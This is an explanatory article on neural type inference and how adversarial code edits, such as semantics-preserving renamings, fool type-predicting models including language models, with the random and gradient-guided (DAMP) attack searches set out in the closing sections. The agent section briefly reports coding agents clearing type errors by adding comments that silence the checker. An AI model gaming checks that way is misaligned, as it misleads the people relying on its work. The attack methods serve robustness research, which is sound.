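# Adversarial robustness of neural type inference for dynamically typed code

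## What neural type prediction is

Neural type inference uses neural networks to predict the types of variables and expressions in code that does not declare them. A type is the kind of value that a piece of code works with, such as a number, a string of text or a list. Researchers developed the method for languages such as JavaScript and Python, which do not require programmers to state types. The best systems of 2026 reproduce more than four in five of the types that programmers had written in test projects. A system can be accurate without being adversarially robust, and many correct predictions become wrong after an edit that does not change the type, such as renaming a variable.

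### Dynamic and gradual typing

A JavaScript programmer can write this function without declaring anything:

```
function greet(name) {
  return "Hello, " + name;
}
```

JavaScript is dynamically typed, which means types belong to run-time values, and a variable may hold a string at one moment and a number at the next. The call `greet("Ada")` gives "Hello, Ada". The calls `greet(7)` and `greet()` give "Hello, 7" and "Hello, undefined" without an error message, though the programmer presumably wanted neither result.

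TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript, lets the programmer change the first line to `function greet(name: string): string {`. A type checker, which tests whether the parts of a program use types consistently, then rejects `greet(7)` before anyone runs the code. The annotations do not change how the program runs, and they are optional, so a team can add them one function at a time. A language design that lets typed and untyped code mix in this way is called gradual typing. Python has supported it since version 3.5, released in 2015.

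Types are also useful for autocompletion and refactoring, which *TypyBench* (Dong, Yang et al., 2025) lists alongside early error detection. An editor that has the type of `name`, a string, can suggest string operations as the programmer writes. A refactoring tool that renames the field `time` in one class needs the types of other variables, because unrelated classes may have a field of the same name. But most code lacks type annotations. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) cites a study of almost ten thousand popular Python repositories in which only 7% used annotations at all. In those repositories, programmers had annotated about 8% of function arguments and return values.

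### What rules can and cannot infer

A static analyser is a program that computes properties of other programs without running them, and a type checker is one kind. A type checker can infer that `greet` returns a string, because adding anything to a string in JavaScript yields a string, but no rule determines the type of `name`, since the `+` operator accepts almost any value there.

An analysis is sound when everything it concludes about a program holds in every possible run. To stay sound, an analyser may have to give an imprecise type, the least precise being one such as `any`, which admits every value. Practical type checkers give up some soundness for convenience, and the TypeScript project lists a sound type system among its non-goals.

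No algorithm can infer exact types for every program. For example, a variable might hold a number until some search finishes and a string afterwards. Whether it ever holds a string depends on whether the search finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Designers of languages such as ML and Haskell avoided this problem by restricting what programmers may write, so that a compiler can find one most general type for nearly every expression. An expression in a gradually typed language may have no such type, and Wei, Goyal and colleagues (2020) give this in *LambdaNet* as one reason the standard inference algorithms do not carry over.

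Practical analysers therefore approximate. If a function could receive an integer or a string, a cautious tool reports both, even when the program only ever passes one of them. The approximation is coarser still for JavaScript and Python. *Deep learning type inference* (Hellendoorn, Bird and colleagues) points to duck typing, where code accepts any object that has the fields and methods it uses, and to `eval`, which runs text as code, so that part of the program does not exist until run time. Most tools respond by giving a type only where it is certain or very likely, as *TypeWriter* (Pradel, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) observes. They leave the other positions blank.

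How many types stay blank depends on the test. Wei and colleagues used the TypeScript compiler's own inference as a baseline, and it matched 9.0% of the types developers had written by hand. That figure understates what the compiler can infer, because TypeScript programmers mostly annotate the places where its inference falls short. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) removed all annotations from twelve Python projects and ran Pyrefly, a current type checker from Meta. Pyrefly resolved 25% of the missing types correctly, and about nine in ten of the types it gave were right.

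Some of the blanks arise because older tools examine so little of a project, not because of undecidability. *Typify* (Aman, Asaduzzaman and Wang, 2026) gives the example of `get_trigger_dict(seqs, maps)`, a function from a language-processing library. Google's checker Pytype reports `Any` for both parameters, although a call elsewhere in the project passes a list of lists of strings as the first. The paper's own analyser traces such calls to the function across the whole project, and where no call helps, it looks up similar annotated code. On a large Python test set, it matched 55.9% of the reference types, while Meta's Pyre Infer matched 10.4%. A separate tool paper, also titled *Typify* (2026), describes an editor extension built on the analyser. When the programmer hovers over an identifier (a name in the code), a panel shows the inferred type and a button that inserts a missing annotation.

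### The prediction task

Neural type inference, also called type prediction, identifies likely types without guaranteeing that they are correct. A programmer reading `greet(name)` similarly expects `name` to be a string without proof. *Typilus* (Allamanis, Ducousso and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an untyped variable called `counter`. Conventional inference will never assign it a type, but a probabilistic method can rate an integer as highly likely.

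The model takes a program $p$ and a position $i$ at which the programmer declared no type, and it returns a probability $P(t \mid p, i)$ for each candidate type $t$. The type with the highest probability is its prediction. If $Q$ is the set of queried positions and $y_{p,i}$ the correct type at each, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(p,i) \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t P(t \mid p, i) = y_{p,i}\right],$$

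where the bracket contributes 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Some papers add a top-5 figure, which counts a position as correct when the right type is among the five likeliest.

The correct types, or labels, come from programmers or from a compiler. Researchers remove programmers' annotations from the code and keep them as the answers, and a compiler can infer more types from them. Wei and colleagues trained on both kinds of label but tested only on the handwritten ones. They also kept each of their 300 TypeScript projects whole when splitting the data and held out 60 for testing, so no test file came from a project used in training. Files in the same project share class names and coding habits, so splitting by file would let a model score higher by memorizing them.

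The programmer annotations used as labels are sometimes wrong. In the machine-learning library fairseq, for example, Typilus predicted `int` where the existing annotation was `float`, and the maintainers accepted the correction. More often, several types are defensible. Oh and colleagues describe a function that builds and returns a list, but whose developer annotated the return type as the broader `Sequence` to keep the interface general. Exact matching counts a prediction of `list` as an error in this case. When Oh and colleagues replaced each mismatched prediction with `Any`, the number of type-checker alarms stayed the same in about 71% of cases. Much of the measured error may therefore be harmless, although type checkers also miss some wrong types.

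### Model families before 2025

Statistical type prediction began with JSNice, a 2015 system for JavaScript that used no deep learning. DeepTyper (Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network and treated the task as translation from code into types. A recurrent network reads the program's tokens, the words and symbols of the code, in both directions. It updates a vector (a list of numbers) at each token, so the vector for a variable such as `name` depends on the code before and after it. The network then uses that vector to compute a probability for each of 11,830 types. It makes a separate prediction for every occurrence of a variable, so it can label the same variable a string on one line and a number on the next. Yee and Guha note in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) that DeepTyper has an extra layer that encourages these predictions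 to agree but cannot enforce it. Paired with a compiler, the model supplied more than 4,000 annotations that the compiler could not infer alone, with over 95% precision.

Wei and colleagues replaced the sequence with a graph. Their system, LambdaNet, first runs a light static analysis that assigns an unknown type to every expression and links the unknowns. Some links record logical facts, such as that the program assigns one variable to another or reads the field `time` of an object. Others record hints, such as two names that share a word. All unknowns start with the same vector, and in each round the network updates every vector from those of its neighbours, so information travels one link further per round. The model predicted 13.6% of types correctly with no rounds, 41.9% with one, and 64.2% with six. With six rounds, the correct type was among its top five predictions 84.5% of the time.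 To make a prediction, the network compares an unknown's final vector with a vector for each candidate type. The candidates include classes that the project itself defines, which a fixed list like DeepTyper's cannot cover. On common library types, where a direct comparison was possible, LambdaNet predicted 75.6% correctly and DeepTyper 61.5%.

Typilus, by Allamanis and colleagues, applied a graph neural network to Python code, with links for syntax, data flow and control flow. It was designed mainly to predict rare types. The corpus held about 49,000 distinct types, of which only 158 occurred more than 100 times, and about a third of all annotations used a rare type. A classifier with a fixed list of types cannot output most rare types. Typilus instead learned to map code positions with the same type to nearby points in a vector space, which raised exact matches on rare types from 4.1% to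 22.4%.

Mir, Latoškinas and colleagues (2021), in *Type4Py*, used the same idea, similarity learning, with simpler inputs: the identifiers, a few tokens around each use, and the types that the file's imports make visible. Training takes positions three at a time, an anchor $a$, a position $s$ of the same type and a position $d$ of a different type, and minimises

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m + \lVert a - s \rVert - \lVert a - d \rVert\right).$$

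The double bars stand for distance and $m$ for a fixed margin. The loss is zero once $d$ is at least $m$ further from the anchor than $s$ is; until then, training pulls $s$ closer and pushes $d$ away. As a result, positions of the same type form a cluster. To predict a type, the model places the new position in the space and finds the nearest labelled points. Each point adds a weight of roughly one over its squared distance to the total for its type, and the model scales the totals to sum to one to get probabilities. In the later comparison by Aman and colleagues, Type4Py matched 51.2% of the reference types, somewhat fewer than their non-neural analyser.

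### Large language models and the state of the task in 2026

A large language model generates types as text, so it doesn't need a list of types or a map of clusters. A tool puts a placeholder where the annotation belongs, and the model fills it in token by token. The probability of a type is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Systems from 2023 either fine-tuned a small code model for the task, as TypeT5 did, or prompted a general model with selected lines of code, as TypeGen did.

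Recent work has concentrated on which code to include in the prompt. *TypePro* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces the data that reaches the placeholder through successive function calls, then gives the model those lines together with candidate types whose fields fit. It predicted the exact type for 86.6% of positions in a TypeScript benchmark, 10.3 percentage points more than the next best method. Oh and colleagues also found that results depended on context in their twelve Python projects. With the model gpt-oss, TypeGen reached 46.5%, while Aider, a general coding assistant that retrieves code from the whole repository, reached 82.4%. TypeT5, the best of the specialised tools, reached 69.3%.

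These systems still use static analysis. Oh and colleagues built SALT on top of Aider. It first propagates types by rule, which correctly types 27% of the positions at 95% precision, and queries the language model only for the rest. After each answer, it runs the rules again. With the model GLM-4.7, SALT reached 85.8%, against 84.1% for Aider alone, at about a fifth of the cost. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 93.1%, but the researchers had removed annotations from only a tenth of the files in that run, so the model could draw on the surrounding typed code.

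Training data also includes public code, so some of these scores may reflect memorization. Dong and colleagues tested language models on whole repositories and scored them by how similar the predicted types were to the real ones. The average score was 0.705 on repositories from before 2024 and 0.649 on newer ones, though the newer repositories may be harder. Still, all twelve projects in the SALT evaluation date from before 2024.

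Agents, which edit files and run tools in a loop, have taken the task beyond single predictions. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) ran ten agents in parallel on two company codebases with 81,000 lines of JavaScript. They cleared all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for $25, which had taken an experienced developer a full working day. However, they left about 409 comments that mark a type error as expected so that the checker accepts it, most of them at places where a real fix would have changed the program's behaviour.

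### Adversarial examples

All of these accuracies were measured on programs as their developers wrote them, apart from the deleted annotations. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model that handled the original correctly now gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The idea became widely known through image classifiers, which could be made to mislabel an image by pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. For a type predictor, the input is a program and the alteration is an edit to its code. For example, renaming `name` to `x` throughout `greet` leaves the parameter's type as `string`, but a model may no longer predict it.

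## Why a correct prediction can rest on the wrong evidence

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, work through such a failure in a short JavaScript function that reads a colour:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
  ...
}
```

Web pages represent colours as strings such as `"#ff8800"`, where each pair of characters after the `#` gives the amount of red, green or blue in base 16. The call `hex.substring(1)` drops the `#`, `parseInt` converts the remaining text to a number in base `radix`, and `v >> 16` shifts that number 16 binary places to the right, which leaves the red part. These lines contain 12 positions with a type to predict, because each occurrence of a variable, literal, call or operation counts separately.

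The model in the example can abstain where it is uncertain. On the original code, it answers at five of the 12 positions, all correctly. It types the call to `substring` as a string with a confidence of 0.9 and gives no type for the parameter `hex`.

Bielik and Vechev then rename `hex` to `color` in both places, which changes neither the program's behavior nor any of its types. But the model now types the parameter as a number and the call to `substring` as a boolean, each with a confidence of 0.9. Number is still its most likely type for `parseInt` and `v`, though its confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Only the prediction for `substring` went from right to wrong, since the model had given no answer for the parameter before the rename.

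### What fixes the type and what merely goes with it

After the renaming, the code still contained everything needed to type the `substring` call. In JavaScript's standard library, only strings have a `substring` method, and it returns a string. A programmer could define another object with a method of that name, but nothing in the function suggests one. Similarly, `parseInt` returns a number whatever its arguments, and the literal `16` is always a number.

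Programmers tend to use the name `hex` for strings of hexadecimal digits, so it correlates with the string type in ordinary code. But the name does not determine the type, and the function would run identically if the parameter were called `color` or `banana`. Graphics code often stores colours as plain numbers, which may be why the model predicted that `color` was a number. No obvious naming habit explains why it predicted that the result of `substring` was a boolean.

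Some names do fix types. The JavaScript engine uses `substring` and `parseInt` to find the code to run, so renaming them here would break the program. In the main experiments of *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) likewise rename only identifiers that a piece of code defines for itself, because renaming an external function can make the code refer to something else. The rest of this section is about names that a programmer chose freely and could change without affecting how the program runs.

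### How much names carry

Researchers estimate how much names contribute through ablation, in which they remove part of a model's input, retrain the model and compare the scores. Allamanis and colleagues did this for Typilus, and Wei and colleagues did it for LambdaNet. In *PYInfer*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021) did it for a recurrent network that reads a Python variable's name and the surrounding code. The scores are not comparable between systems because the test data and lists of types differed.

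| System | Source | Full model | Reduced input | Score with reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typilus | Allamanis and colleagues | 54.6% | names only | 38.8% |
| PYInfer | Cui and colleagues | 81.2% | name only | 40.2% |
| LambdaNet, four rounds | Wei and colleagues | 62.0% | no contextual links | 47.5% |
| LambdaNet, four rounds | Wei and colleagues | 62.0% | no logical links | 36.2% |

The names-only version of Typilus has no graph network and predicts a type from the words in an identifier, such as `num` and `nodes` in `numNodes`. It scores 38.8% (37.6% in the paper's running text). Always guessing the same type would score lower, since strings, booleans and integers together make up only about 34% of the labels. Names therefore carry a good deal of information about types.

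This ablation cannot measure how much the full model relies on names. Allamanis and colleagues trained the reduced model from scratch, so it had to learn whatever it could from names, but the full model may reach many of the same answers from other evidence. Measuring its reliance would require keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the names in its input, as Bielik and Vechev do in the colour example.

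An ablation that does not lower accuracy is just as hard to interpret. When Allamanis and colleagues removed the data-flow links between successive uses of a variable, Typilus scored 54.7%, practically the same as before. They explain that other links already connect all occurrences of the variable. So the full model may well have used the data-flow links, while the retrained one got the same information from the other links.

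PYInfer's name-only score probably understates how much type information names carry. The full model reads the variable's line and 128 tokens on either side of it. Without that context, all variables with the same name and type look identical, and after Cui and colleagues removed the duplicates, about 840,000 of the 3.5 million examples remained. They acknowledge that the shortage of data contributed to the drop in score. Removing duplicates also made the test harder, because a common pair such as `i` and integer counts only once in the reduced data. If Cui and colleagues removed duplicates before splitting the data, as they did in their main experiment, no test pair of name and type occurred in training, and the model had to generalise from similar names.

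The network was also trained on typeshed, a collection of handwritten type declarations for Python libraries that contains no function bodies. With little evidence besides parameter names, it reached 41.7% on the 50 most common types.

Cui and colleagues took the labels for PYInfer's main data from PySonar2, a static analyser that infers types from the code and ignores what the words in a variable's name mean. A tool with access to enough of the project could therefore recover every label without that information. Names alone were still enough to predict two in five of the labels. A network trained on such data can often get the same answer from either the name or the rest of the code, and the labels give it no reason to rely on the more dependable evidence.

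LambdaNet's accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points without its contextual links (the hints) and by 25.8 points without its logical links (the facts). Training was unstable without the logical links, so the second drop may be overstated. The contextual links mattered most for types that a project defines itself, where removing them cut accuracy from 48.4% to 27.2%. Programmers often name a variable after its class, and Wei and colleagues found that choosing the class whose name shares the most words with the variable's name is right for 24.1% of these types.

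The 14.5 points are only a rough indication of what names contributed, because LambdaNet's two kinds of links don't fully separate names from other evidence. Some contextual links connect an access such as `network.time` to every class with a field called `time`, which is evidence from how the program uses the variable. The logical links still include field names.

### How a distant edit reaches a prediction

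A model can type the result of `parseInt(...)` from the function's name alone. Most of the networks nevertheless process the whole file. Bielik and Vechev point out that a file can run to hundreds of lines, and that any change to it can then affect every prediction.

DeepTyper reads the tokens in both directions, so a change anywhere can alter every vector. In a graph network, information travels one link per round, but some links span the file. Typilus connects every identifier to a node for each word it contains, so `numNodes` and `getNodes` are only a few links apart, however many lines separate them. The network runs for eight rounds, which is enough for information to pass between them. Renaming `getNodes` changes the vector at that point and also removes a path through the graph.

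Letting information travel further through a graph network improves accuracy. In *Advanced Graph-Based Deep Learning for Probabilistic Type Inference*, Ye, Zhao and Sarkar (2020) trained a graph network for JavaScript with between two and 12 rounds of message passing. Accuracy rose with every increase, though it had nearly levelled off by eight rounds. Adding a layer that reads the file's tokens in sequence raised it from 84.3% to 86.4%. Type information travels far in real programs, for instance from a literal through several function calls to a parameter. A network that can receive it also receives irrelevant information along the way, which is why Bielik and Vechev train their models to discard the parts of a program that a prediction does not need.

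The number of possible edits grows quickly with the amount of code a model reads. A file with 20 renameable identifiers and 1,000 candidate names for each has about $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ renamed versions. Renaming does not change the types, so a fully robust prediction would have to be correct for every version.

### Why one renaming is a large change

Slight changes to pixels can fool image classifiers. Code can't be changed as gradually, because no valid program lies halfway between one that names a variable `hex` and one that names it `color`. The network represents each word as a learned vector, so renaming a variable replaces one vector with another everywhere the variable occurs. Bielik and Vechev argue that a single such edit disrupts a model far more than a slight change to a pixel.

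A general inequality shows what is lost. Suppose that a network $f$ is smooth, in the sense that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le L \, \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

If $x'$ differs from $x$ by a tiny amount, the right-hand side is small unless $L$ is very large, so a confident prediction will not change. After a renaming, the distance between $x$ and $x'$ depends on how far apart training placed the two words. The inequality still holds, but that distance may be large enough for it to allow any answer.

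Renaming can also delete information. Ye and colleagues' basic network has a separate vector for each of the 10,000 most frequent names and one shared vector for all others. If a programmer replaces a common name with a rare one, the network receives the shared vector, which indicates only that the name is not among those 10,000.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the dependence

One model might infer that `hex` is a string from the call to `substring`, while another infers it from the name. As long as parameters called `hex` are strings, both models are right and get the same score. Their predictions would differ only on programs where the name and the operations point to different types, which are rare in ordinary code because programmers choose names to fit what the variables hold.

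Testing on unfamiliar projects does not solve this problem, because a model can still rely on naming conventions that programmers share across projects, such as `i` for an integer. Bielik and Vechev kept each project whole when they split their data, and they removed files that closely resembled one another, but neither precaution removes these shared conventions. When Cui and colleagues merged typeshed's declarations for Python's standard library with those for third-party packages, about 30% of the name-type pairs were duplicates. They attribute this to programmers giving similar names to variables with similar functions.

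Shen and colleagues relate this to shortcut learning, where a model scores well on standard tests by using a feature that becomes unreliable when conditions change. They compare it with earlier work on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words, but it will then wrongly predict that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". Researchers exposed this shortcut by writing test sentences in which word overlap gives the wrong answer, much as controlled renaming exposes shortcuts in models of code.

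Selecting models by accuracy can strengthen their dependence on names. Ye and colleagues found that splitting names into smaller pieces, so that the network could make sense of rare ones, raised accuracy from 84.3% to 86.9%, a slightly larger gain than the one from reading the whole file. They also let the network learn how much weight to give each neighbour, since some are better evidence than others. In `x = "hello" + y`, for example, the string literal is much stronger evidence of the type of `x` than the name `y` is. Accuracy with learned weights was 83.6%, slightly lower than with a plain average. The network may have failed to learn useful weights, or better weighting may matter little on ordinary code, where the literal and the name seldom disagree.

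### When the name is the best evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model should ignore names. In `greet(name)`, the parameter's name is the best evidence there is. Wei and colleagues give a case in which the name settles more than one type:

```
function restore(network) {
  network.time = readNumber("time.txt");
}
```

The code requires only that `network` has a field called `time`, and many classes may have one. The project defines a class `MyNetwork` with such a field, and it is the most likely type for `network` because both names contain the word "network". Since `readNumber` returns a number, the `time` field of `MyNetwork` is then probably also a number. A tool that ignored names could not determine either type.

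Programmers also rely on names and other cues when they read code. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find certain errors faster, and others in which misleading cues in code led them to misinterpret it at first. *When Names Disappear* (2025) therefore treats names and program structure as two complementary channels of meaning.

What separates useful evidence from a shortcut is whether the rest of the code already determines the type. Let $n$ stand for the names that the programmer chose and $s$ for everything else in the program. By Bayes' rule, an ideal predictor would give type $t$ the probability

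$$P(t \mid s, n) = \frac{P(n \mid t, s)\, P(t \mid s)}{\sum_{t'} P(n \mid t', s)\, P(t' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code leaves a 60% chance that a variable is a string and a 40% chance that it is a number, and that programmers would call 1 in 1,000 such strings `count`, but 50 in 1,000 such numbers. If the variable is called `count`, the probability of a number rises from 40% to $0.4 \times 0.05 / (0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.001)$, or about 97%. The prediction then rests mostly on the name, and rightly. But if the code allows only a string, $P(\text{number} \mid s)$ is zero, and it stays zero whatever the name is.

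The call to `substring` in the colour example is practically a case of the latter sort. A model that changes its answer there when `hex` becomes `color` was relying on a shortcut, even though its original answer was correct. In `greet`, by contrast, renaming `name` to `x` removes real evidence. A person who saw only the new version would also be less sure, and the reasonable response is lower confidence or no answer. If the new name is `count`, even an ideal predictor may be confidently wrong. A test that counts every changed answer as a failure will therefore count some that no model could avoid.

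Shen and colleagues used this criterion to pick 317 Python variables whose types followed from nearby code. Renaming them changed the accuracy of three language models by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points. The variables were selected with a deliberately cautious automatic filter, which accepts a case only if an analyser can infer the type without the name. The analyser may miss types that do follow from the code, so a collection built this way will leave out some of the shortcuts.

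## Which edits are allowed and how a harmful one is found

Renaming `hex` to `color` is a fair test of a type predictor because every correct type stays the same, whereas an edit that turned the parameter into a number would change the correct type. Testing a model therefore requires a set of edits that preserve the correct types and a method for finding which of them cause wrong predictions.

### Keeping the behaviour and keeping the label

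A semantics-preserving edit leaves a program's behaviour the same. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that, on every possible input, the original and edited programs return the same value or raise the same error, and have the same effects outside the program. If one finishes, the other must too.

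A label-preserving edit only has to leave the correct type at the queried position unchanged. Changing `v >> 16` to `v >> 7` in the colour function gives a different result, but the literal and the result of the shift are both still numbers. Bielik and Vechev allow such edits because type prediction doesn't require the program's behaviour to stay the same. Under their definition, label-preserving edits include all semantics-preserving edits, as well as some that change behaviour, like the changed shift.

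This containment holds because they require a semantics-preserving edit to keep the label too, which identical behaviour does not guarantee. In JavaScript, `"Total: " + 5` and `"Total: " + "5"` produce the same text, but the type of the second operand changes from number to string. Some edits that researchers use for other tasks have the same problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of robustness tests, lists replacing a character such as `'A'` with its numeric code, 65, and *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) lists conversions between boolean and integer literals. These edits should not change a bug detector's answer, but a type predictor queried at the literal should give a different type after the edit.

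### The edits used for type prediction

Bielik and Vechev use twelve kinds of edit. The code below adapts their examples to JavaScript.

| Edit | Before | After | Meant to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `red = v` | `red = n` | behaviour and type |
| Rename an object's field | `pixel.red` | `pixel.r` | behaviour and type |
| Rename a property where the object is created | `{red: v}` | `{r: v}` | behaviour and type |
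| Replace a number | `v >> 16` | `v >> 7` | type |
| Replace a string | `"get"` | `"load"` | type |
| Replace a boolean | `true` | `false` | type |
| Add a parameter | `function inc(x)` | `function inc(x, y)` | type |
| Add an argument | `inc(x)` | `inc(x, 3 * 4)` | type |
| Wrap in a ternary expression | `v` | `(5 > 2) ? v : v` | behaviour and type |
| Wrap in an array access | `v` | `[v, v][0]` | behaviour and type |
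| Insert an unused expression | (nothing) | `7 - 2;` | behaviour and type |
| Insert an unused object | (nothing) | `({x: y, z: 3 + 1});` | behaviour and type |

A ternary expression picks one of two values depending on a condition, so it always gives `v` when both values are `v`. The array access builds a list of two copies of `v` and selects one. When an edit needs extra code, the search copies an expression from the program or builds a random one from constants, nested up to three levels deep.

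The first six edits only replace words, while the other six change the program's structure. Wrapping `v` puts it deeper in the syntax tree, which changes its neighbours in a graph network. Adding an unused expression gives the network irrelevant code to process.

### What makes an edit valid

A renaming has to change the declaration and every use together, so it usually changes the text in several places. If an edit renamed `hex` in the parameter list but not in `hex.substring(1)`, that call would refer to a variable that no longer exists.

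The new name must not collide with one already in use. Renaming `hex` to `radix` would produce two parameters with the same name, which JavaScript rejects in this kind of function. Renaming `radix` to `parseInt` is worse, because the result still looks like a valid program:

```
(hex, parseInt) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), parseInt);
```

The call now refers to the parameter, which holds a number, so the program crashes. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, check that no existing variable has the new name before they try it. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, choose several new names at once in some of their tests and require them all to be different.

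The test must also track the queried position. Inserting `7 - 2;` at the top of the function shifts every later token, so a test that kept the old position number would compare the prediction for one token with the correct type of another. Bielik and Vechev therefore treat the program and the position as a pair and update both.

### Edits that look safe but are not

JavaScript code can reach a field by name or through a string:

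```
pixel = { red: 255 };
a = pixel.red;
b = pixel["red"];
```

If a tool renames `red` to `r` in only the first two lines, the third line reads a field that no longer exists, and `b` is no longer a number. A careful tool could catch this mistake, but it could not always catch the same mistake when the code uses `pixel[channel]`, where the program computes the string at run time, or when the object arrives as text from a server.

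Reflection, in which a program inspects its own code or variables, causes similar trouble. AngularJS, an older framework for web applications, can read the names of a function's parameters to decide what to pass in, so renaming a parameter can break the program. The web framework Express treats any handler with four parameters as an error handler, so adding an unused fourth parameter to an ordinary handler stops Express from calling it for ordinary requests. In Python, the built-in function `locals()` returns the current variables and their names, so renaming a variable can change the result. Mahmud and colleagues point out that even adding code that never runs, such as an unused method, can change the behaviour of a program that uses reflection.

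They had to guard against other hazards when editing whole Python projects. Their rewriting of `for` loops inserts calls to the built-in functions `iter` and `next`, but a project may define its own functions with those names. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for strings, so the tool needs to infer types before making the edit. Such cases are rare, but one edited version of a project contains thousands of changes. If a rule were wrong at one site in 1,000, for example, a version with 3,000 changes would have a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake.

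Mahmud and colleagues tested their rules by applying each of 14 edits at every suitable place in three Python projects and running the projects' own tests, about 43,000 in all. Every test gave the same outcome as before the edits. They call this evidence rather than proof, because tests cannot reveal a change in code they do not run.

Earlier edits often had less scrutiny. Hort and colleagues found 94 kinds of supposedly semantics-preserving edit in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them from code that four publications had shared. They inspected up to 20 edited functions for each kind and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code does. The share of wrong test programs could be much smaller, because a kind of edit that fails in one function out of 20 may be correct in the other 19.

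In type prediction, an edit can safely change a program's behaviour as long as it preserves the correct type. For example, replacing `next()` with `[next(), next()][0]` calls the function twice, which may greatly affect the program, but the result has the same type. An edit is harmful if it changes the correct type, because the test then counts a correct prediction as wrong. Adding an argument can do this. In jQuery, a widely used JavaScript library, `link.attr("href")` returns a string, while `link.attr("href", "x")` sets the value and returns an object. Changing a constant can also change the type, since `["a", 1][0]` is a string and `["a", 1][1]` is a number.

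A tester could allow for edits that change the correct type by recomputing it after every edit, but this would mean running a static analyser, or the program itself, on each edited version. Bielik and Vechev therefore prefer edits that don't need this check.

### What the search is looking for

Let $x$ be a program with a queried position, $y$ the correct type there and $\Delta(x)$ the set of valid edits. The model $f$ has a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model gives the correct type a lower probability. The worst combination of edits $\delta$ solves

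$$\max_{\delta \subseteq \Delta(x)} \ell\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big),$$

where $x + \delta$ is the edited program. A tester usually doesn't need the worst case, since a single combination that makes the model answer wrongly is enough.

A file with 20 names to change has too many possible renamings to try them all. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof uses an edit and a loss function designed for the purpose, so it does not show that finding a harmful renaming is that difficult. All the methods below use an approximate search, so a harmful edit may still exist when they find none.

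### Random search

Bielik and Vechev used random search in their experiments, although they call it greedy. Each try has four steps:

1. Draw a rate $t$ from a normal distribution, written $\mathcal{N}(0.1, 0.4)$ in the paper.
2. Go through the positions in the program and edit each one with probability $t$.
3. Where several edits are possible at a position, pick one at random.
4. Run the model on the result and check whether its answer is wrong.

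Because the rate is random, some tries change a few names and others change most of the file. The rate is negative in roughly two draws out of five, which presumably leaves the program unchanged. In their evaluation, Bielik and Vechev made 1,000 tries with renaming edits for each queried position and another 300 that combined renaming with structural edits.

Structural edits got fewer tries, and a likely reason is that they take longer. Applying word replacements and renamings once across the whole training set takes 0.1 seconds, while structural edits take 7 seconds. A renaming leaves the program's structure intact, so the software can swap entries directly in the arrays of numbers it feeds to the network. For a structural edit, it has to turn the arrays back into programs, change the programs and convert them to arrays again. At these speeds, 1,000 rounds of renaming take under two minutes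 and 300 rounds of structural edits take 35 minutes, excluding the time the model needs to make predictions.

Random search works with any kind of edit and any model, including one that outsiders can only query. But it doesn't use any information from the model to choose its edits. If a prediction depends on one name out of 20, most of the changes in each try are wasted, and the search may never draw the one replacement that would have worked.

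### Gradient-guided renaming

Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), a method by Yefet and colleagues, uses the model to choose a new name. Training a network involves computing a gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input instead.

A name has no gradient as it stands, because to the network it is only a row number in a table of vectors. DAMP therefore represents it as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. If $v$ is this vector, $\eta$ a step size and $\ell$ the loss for the correct answer $y$, the method computes

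$$v' = v + \eta \, \nabla_v \, \ell(f(x), y)$$

and takes the name with the largest entry in $v'$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary is `hex`, `color`, `count` and `text`. The variable is called `hex`, so $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. If the gradient is $(0.1, 0.8, 2.5, -0.4)$ and the step size is 1, then $v' = (1.1, 0.8, 2.5, -0.4)$, and the method tries `count`, the name with the largest entry. This estimate may be wrong, because the gradient is reliable only for tiny changes and swapping names is a large change. DAMP therefore renames the variable throughout the program and runs the model. If the model's answer has not changed, DAMP computes a new gradient from the new name and repeats the step. It can also test several of the highest-scoring names at each step, and it stops when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

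To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that answer. To insert dead code, the method adds an unused variable and finds a name for it with the same search.

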